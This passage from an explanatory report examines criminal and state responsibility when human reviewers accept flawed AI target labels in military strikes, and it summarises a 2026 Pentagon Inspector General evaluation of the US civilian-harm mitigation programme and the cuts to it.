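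McFarland has suggested that knowledge should include wilful blindness, in which a person suspects the truth and avoids confirming it. Coco notes that no ICC decision has adopted this reading. Even if the court adopted it, it might still find that the reviewer had not intended to attack civilians.

The crime of causing excessive harm is also narrower than the rule it enforces. The ICC Statute requires the harm to be "clearly" excessive in relation to the "overall" military advantage. A footnote to the court's definition of the crime requires the accused to have personally judged that the harm would be excessive. Coco thinks automation bias will usually prevent that judgement. Perversely, a commander who relies on the cut-off value instead of judging the harm may be harder to convict than one who concludes that the harm is excessive and attacks anyway.

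Other legal systems may accept a less demanding state of mind. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I includes recklessness, where a person accepts the possibility of a result without being certain of it, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed this approach for attacks on civilians. A country could also make negligence a crime, which would cover people who missed a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The table applies these standards to a reviewer who approves an attack on a "rocket store" that is really a home.

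| What happened | Attacking civilians under the ICC Statute | Offence requiring recklessness | Offence requiring negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew it was only a home and approved anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saw laundry, suspected a mistake and took the risk | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
| Never doubted the label or opened a photograph that would have exposed it | No | No | Possibly |
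| Had no evidence against the label and no reason to doubt it | No | No | Probably not |

The third reviewer shows what the earlier section called weak automation bias, and only an offence based on negligence might apply. Under the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal laws, the reviewer's failure to see the risk would have to be a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. If everyone in the unit approved labels without opening photographs, the reviewer could argue that this was normal practice, but a court might find the practice unreasonable.

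A mistake of fact can defeat a charge that requires intent and knowledge even if it is unreasonable, but it must be honest. A very unreasonable mistake can be evidence that the accused is lying about what they believed. A mistake about which civilian the machine has selected is no defence, because the attacker still means to attack a civilian.

Commanders can be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. The usual view is that a human subordinate must first have committed a crime, and a machine cannot be that subordinate. If the reviewer is innocent because of an honest mistake, the commander probably cannot be convicted on this basis either. Buchan and Tsagourias have proposed counting the prohibited act itself as the crime, whoever or whatever carried it out, but Coco finds no support for this yet in practice or case law.

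Coco suggests that lawmakers consider offences based on negligence, or even offences that require no guilty state of mind, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. This might encourage reviewers to check more carefully, and would reflect the fact that carelessness can kill as many people as malice. But the reviewer often has the least control over the software or the time available. Punishing reviewers for accepting wrong labels could also lead them to reject correct warnings about civilians, if they thought rejecting an output was always the safer choice.

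### When the state is responsible

The ICRC emphasises that the parties to a conflict remain responsible for the effects of their software, as do individuals. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state party is responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces, even if no one is convicted, and may have to pay compensation for violations. A state could breach its duty to take precautions by giving reviewers a tool it had never tested, even if every reviewer acted honestly.

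If a mistake was honest and reasonable, the state may not have breached that duty either, because the duty concerns how carefully the force acted. Whether a mistake was reasonable depends on what information was available and to whom. In the Minab case described earlier, an analyst had reportedly recorded changes to the site in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. If an officer reviewing the target had no access to that tool, it would be hard to blame them for not using it. The state would be in a weaker position, because its staff had the information but its systems did not make it available to the people who needed it.

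### Records of the choices made

The logs discussed earlier, which record what a reviewer saw and opened, can help an inquiry identify automation bias. To judge whether a force minimised harm, investigators also need to know which other weapons, times and targets it considered, how many civilian deaths it expected from each and why it rejected them. Without this information, they could confirm that the force estimated 8 civilian deaths but not learn that a night attack would have reduced the estimate to 3.

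They also need a statement of the expected military advantage written before the attack, because a commander who describes it afterwards may unconsciously exaggerate it to match the number of dead. The force should keep the software version and input data it used, because rerunning an estimate on an updated map could hide the original error.

Coco mentions a proposal to require operators to explain fully why they accepted a machine's target or chose not to block it. Investigators could test these explanations, but reviewers with long queues might copy the same sentence into every file. A question asking for one fact that the software had not used would be harder to answer by habit, and investigators could check the answer later.

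### The US civilian-harm programme

The United States began building a system for such records in 2022, as part of its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, with a deadline at the end of September 2025. The Pentagon's watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), found in an evaluation published on 13 May 2026 that the department had made progress but had not fully achieved any objective on time. The Joint Staff disagreed, saying that the first objective, setting up a steering committee, was complete by December 2024.

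According to the main finding, the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four by February 2025, but an appendix lists six as mostly completed and five as partly completed. That month, senior officials proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which provides commands with analysis and training. The defence secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the work had already stopped. The steering committee no longer met, the centre had lost leaders and many staff, and the Army had stopped funding a shared data platform. By July 2025, the inspector general considered every objective at risk.

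The cuts do not explain all the delays. Hiring had been slow, and the steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024, according to the inspector general. The Joint Staff disputes the criticism of the committee.

One objective was to reduce target misidentification and cognitive bias. The Joint Special Operations Command had developed its own bias training and included it in mission rehearsals and preparation for deployment. The Army had reopened a school for red teams, groups that independently challenge a plan's assumptions, but later stopped funding its instructors. The inspector general wanted standard bias training for all commands, particularly because most had not recently carried out strikes and had less experienced staff. The evaluation did not test whether any of this training reduced errors.

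The inspector general also found that the Joint Staff had not set the level of intelligence confidence needed to positively identify a target. The Joint Staff had standardised the vocabulary for expressing certainty, but only in doctrine, which is advisory. It replied that the plan required nothing more. Without a common threshold, two commands could receive the same "high confidence" label and differ on whether it justified an attack.

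The data platform was meant to standardise reports of civilian harm across the commands. The main finding describes it as on track for first use in October 2025, but according to an appendix, testing had shown it was unusable, with serious problems in its interfaces and data management. It might therefore have missed that date even with funding. Most commands had set up teams to assess reports of civilian harm, but only a few had practised using them. The Joint Staff had not set minimum standards for these assessments, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to consult.

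Records were already poor before the plan. A 2021 evaluation by the same office found that US Central Command had followed its procedures for strikes, but that its civilian casualty reports might contain errors and omissions. Without complete records, Central Command could not show that its subordinate commands had followed policy, or learn properly from what went wrong.

The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have, and recommended a plan to ensure compliance. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, saw no need for a plan. He said the department was complying because it had appointed the required senior official and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the official must also oversee compliance with the policy, including uniform standards for records and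 investigations, and left the recommendation open.

Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told a House committee that some of the disruption came from restructuring, not an effort to scrap the programme, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Critics consider the inspector general too cautious. Just Security published a commentary arguing that the evaluation reveals actual violations of policy and federal law. A former head of harm assessments at the centre called the evaluation a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026). In the same article, the commander overseeing the war in Iran is reported as saying that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The unfinished platform could have helped, though a database can't replace investigators who speak to witnesses.

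According to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, the defence secretary offered commanders three options for the civilian protection programme in early 2025. None chose to eliminate it, nine preferred to keep it with 65 per cent fewer staff, and two asked to keep it in full. Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. ProPublica also reports that the Pentagon may partly revive the programme.

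In *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, Turse (2026) reports that the Pentagon has developed an AI assistant to speed up civilian protection work. If staff use it to assess reports of civilian deaths, they could rely on it too much, as reviewers can before an attack. An assessor who first reads an AI summary that labels a report "not credible" might never contact the family who made it.
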